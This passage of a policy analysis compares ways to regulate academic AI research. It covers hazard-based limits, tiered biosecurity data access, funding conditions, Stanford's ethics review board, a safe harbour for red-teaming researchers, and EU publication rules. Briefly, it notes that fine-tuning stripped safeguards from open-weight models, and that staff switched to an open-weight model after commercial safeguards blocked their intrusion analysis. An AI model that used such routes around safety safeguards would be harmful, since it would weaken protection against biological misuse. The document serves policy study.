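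The state acts cover only frontier models, so ending an exemption would have no effect on smaller ones. Legislators would also have to extend the acts to smaller models with a listed capability. This would answer Newsom's objection that SB 1047 left out small, specialised models.

The laboratory or a government evaluator would have to test for each capability. Testing could take a small biology group weeks, and some tests would need data on dangerous viruses that few laboratories should hold. A model that passes can also become dangerous later. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that fine-tuning has stripped safeguards from open-weight models and restored access to hazardous information about pandemic agents.

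A rule that applies only after someone demonstrates a capability also gives laboratories a reason not to look for it. Legislators could avoid this by requiring a test whenever a team trains on certain kinds of data, since the team knows what data it is using before it knows what the model can do.

### Controlled access to biological data and models

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data itself. New pathogen data would be sorted into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists agreed on early safety rules for their field.

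| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed accounts, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts or avoid detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, harmful or resistant to treatment | Approved uses, in a secure environment |
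| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

The vast majority of biological data would stay at level 0. At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a trusted research environment, a locked-down computing system that holds the data. Staff would check any results before releasing them, and a team that trained a model on high-hazard data there could not take the raw weights away. English researchers already analyse health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform, but these systems have not yet handled large AI training runs.

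Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise rules, such as which virus families and how much data each level covers. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The board would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

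These rules would apply to everyone, so a company would gain nothing by presenting its work as a university's. Secure computing on this scale is expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering some of its running costs. Without federal funding, small laboratories might have to abandon the most sensitive work.

The plan has a large gap, because it covers only data that scientists have yet to produce. Anyone could still train a model on what is already in public databases. It also assumes that a model needs data on a subject to become good at it. The evidence for this is mixed:

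- Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the protein model ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses, as Bloomfield and colleagues note.
- *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which ESM3 still reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information in a large fraction of attempts.

The second finding shows that developers can't rely on removing data. It doesn't show that ESM3 can design new threats, because someone who can supply part of a known protein already has some of the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models learned enough from plain genetic sequences.

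A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but a biological model can't recognize the user's intent or refuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore proposes combining several controls, including tiered access to models and restrictions on releasing weights. A laboratory would have to keep the model on its own servers and decide who could use it, which would require staff and make it harder for other scientists to modify the model.

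Open-source advocates may find data controls easier to accept than limits on weights. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that open release becomes safer if people who download a model can't get the data needed to restore its hazardous abilities.

### Conditions on grants and public computing

Governments can also attach duties to the funding and computing power they give universities. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives American academics computing time on public and donated machines. Its operators could require anyone who trains a large or biological model there to report incidents and to assess the risks before publishing the weights. They would be well placed to check, because they allocate the chips and would easily notice a request for enough chip-hours to train a frontier model.

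New York could do the same without amending the RAISE Act. It could write the duties into the agreements that researchers sign to use Empire AI, the state's shared computing centre.

These conditions would require little more of a laboratory than filling in another form, but scientists already fill in many. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of American research universities, has long pressed federal agencies to reduce and harmonise their requirements. It would have good reason to object if each agency wrote its own AI conditions.

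Bloomfield and colleagues oppose relying on funding conditions in the long term, because these leave private research to voluntary commitments. But if Congress is slow, they want agencies such as NIH to act first, as NIH did when it developed early rules for research on human subjects. Funding conditions leave a particularly large gap in AI. In the joint-training case, the company could supply all the money and chips, so no public funder would have any influence over the project. Conditions on public computing would be more useful in the biology-model case, since the laboratory may well apply for a grant or public machine time.

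### Review boards and Stanford's experiment

Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that the boards have no authority over dual-use concerns or over what others do with published findings. A team that trains a model without human subjects may therefore face no review.

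In 2020 Stanford created a different kind of board, the Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. A Stanford AI institute would not release a grant until the applicants had completed the review. Applicants wrote a page or more on how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. After the usual scientific review, at least two professors from different fields read each proposal the institute wanted to fund and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel could approve a project, request changes or recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision.

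The panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported them all. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones. On 26 of the smaller grants, reviewers identified risks that the applicants had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58 per cent said the ethics review had influenced their project's design. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made, though six others expected the review to shape their work later. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The results show that scientists will tolerate such a process, but provide little evidence that it prevents harm.

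The review could be lenient. In one case, a team developing AI to analyse remote-sensing data acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use its models for surveillance. The reviewers objected that acknowledging the risk did nothing to prevent it, but they approved the project without requiring a reply.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Together these cost less than a single frontier training run, so the board has never had to review such a run. It found a risk of deliberate misuse in 61 per cent of projects. One of these, which a compute threshold would almost certainly have missed, was a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. The team realised that someone could use it to find poisons and offered to monitor its use, and the panel encouraged stronger measures.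 The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, which led the board to start developing its own.

The review continued after the trial. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

The applicants' burden was modest, and none of those interviewed wanted a shorter statement. Finding enough qualified reviewers is harder, so Stanford HAI suggested that the National Science Foundation add one or two to its existing panels instead of creating separate panels. Bloomfield and colleagues object more fundamentally that universities are not objective enough to oversee dangerous research themselves. The record of biosafety committees gives some support to both local expertise and outside checks.

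A board that reviews only one funder's grants would not review company-funded projects. *Pushing the Limits* (Gold, 2026) proposes that university ethics review cover computationally intensive research because of its environmental impact. If universities applied that rule to all funding sources, they would learn about a large training run before it started, even if the review focused on energy use.

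### A safe harbour for safety researchers

An exemption for developers does little for academics who test companies' models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualified, which would make it harder to favour friendly researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter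 supporting the idea in March 2024. CyberScoop reports that the security company HackerOne has since developed a framework that companies can adopt.

Legislators have not adopted these proposals. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 analysis by the security research group disclose.io, found no safe harbour in any of ten state measures or in the FRONTIER Act. It argues that requiring developers to plan for cyberattacks gives them another reason to block questions from legitimate security researchers, though it acknowledges that this is an inference. Such blocking already occurs. In July, commercial models' safeguards blocked the first attempts by the AI company Hugging Face to analyse an intrusion, and its staff switched to an open-weight model.

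Disclose.io also objects that New York exempts universities but not independent researchers. It wants each law to state that developers do not have to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user has permission to test. Connecticut's 2026 law partly does this by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access.

A safe harbour would cost a laboratory almost nothing, although a university that vetted researchers for companies would need staff to do it. An attacker might still pose as a researcher. The proposal does not excuse anyone who trains a model from a developer's duties, so it creates no new way for company work to pass as academic, though it leaves the existing ways open.

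### Protecting publication in the EU

Wernick and Meding argue that uploading a model can end the EU's research exemptions. They want the EU to protect scientific publication by amending the AI Act or issuing an authoritative interpretation of it. They also propose giving researchers who still have duties the same concessions as small companies, including simpler paperwork. They accept that some systems are too dangerous to publish even for science, but they argue that rules written for product manufacturers identify those systems poorly, and they would prefer safeguards designed for research.

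An amendment would be safer than guidance, because a court could follow the text of Article 2(6) even if the Commission advised otherwise. With a clear rule, academic teams would not have to seek legal advice or, for general-purpose models, produce much of the documentation. Universities would judge for themselves whether they qualified, and the Commission would probably check only after a complaint.

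Companies could use this proposal to avoid the law unless legislators limited it. A company could have its academic partner publish a model and then build products on it, and nobody would have the provider's duties. Wernick and Meding agree that research exemptions must not help companies escape these duties. Legislators could borrow the copyright rule on preferential access, but a company that downloaded the weights at the same time as everyone else would still satisfy it. They could also exclude models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations from the exemption, which would keep nearly all academic releases exempt and the largest models subject to the law.

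### The two cases compared

The table applies each rule as if the project were within its territory. No existing AI safety law clearly imposes duties on the laboratory in the biology-model case. The proposals that would do so base those duties on the model's hazards, its training data or its funding.

| Rule or proposal | Joint-training case | Biology-model case |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing rules** | | |
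| New York RAISE Act | University exempt for academic research on AI models; company keeps its duties | No duties |
| California SB 53 | Duties only for a partner that used more than 10^26 operations itself | No duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Both partners probably have duties | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Full duties for a model with systemic risk, probably from release in the Union | Probably no duties |
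| US export controls | Weights exempt if both partners can and will publish them | Published weights exempt |
| US policy on high-risk biology | Does not apply | Professor must assess the project if it has federal funding, but may publish |
| **Proposals** | | |
| Academic research defined by its terms | University loses its exemption if the company gets exclusive rights or uses the model commercially | No change |
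| Incident reports and security only | University must report incidents and protect unreleased weights | No change |
| FRONTIER Act | Both partners owe transparency and incident reports; company may owe more | No duties |
| Limit based on hazardous capability | University loses its exemption if the model has a listed capability | Duties if the model has a listed capability and the law covers small models |
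| Biosecurity Data Levels | Applies only if the partners train on new restricted data | No limits with existing data; weights stay in a secure environment if the team uses new high-hazard data |
| Conditions on public funding or computing | No duties if the company supplies the money and chips | Duties if the laboratory uses a public grant or machine |
| University review board | Review only if the board covers company-funded work | Review before funding; board may ask the team to withhold the weights |
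| Safe harbour | Outsiders can test the company's model more safely; no change for the partners | Little effect, because anyone can test published weights |
| EU protection for publication | Depends on the limits for company partners and large models | Confirms that the team may publish |
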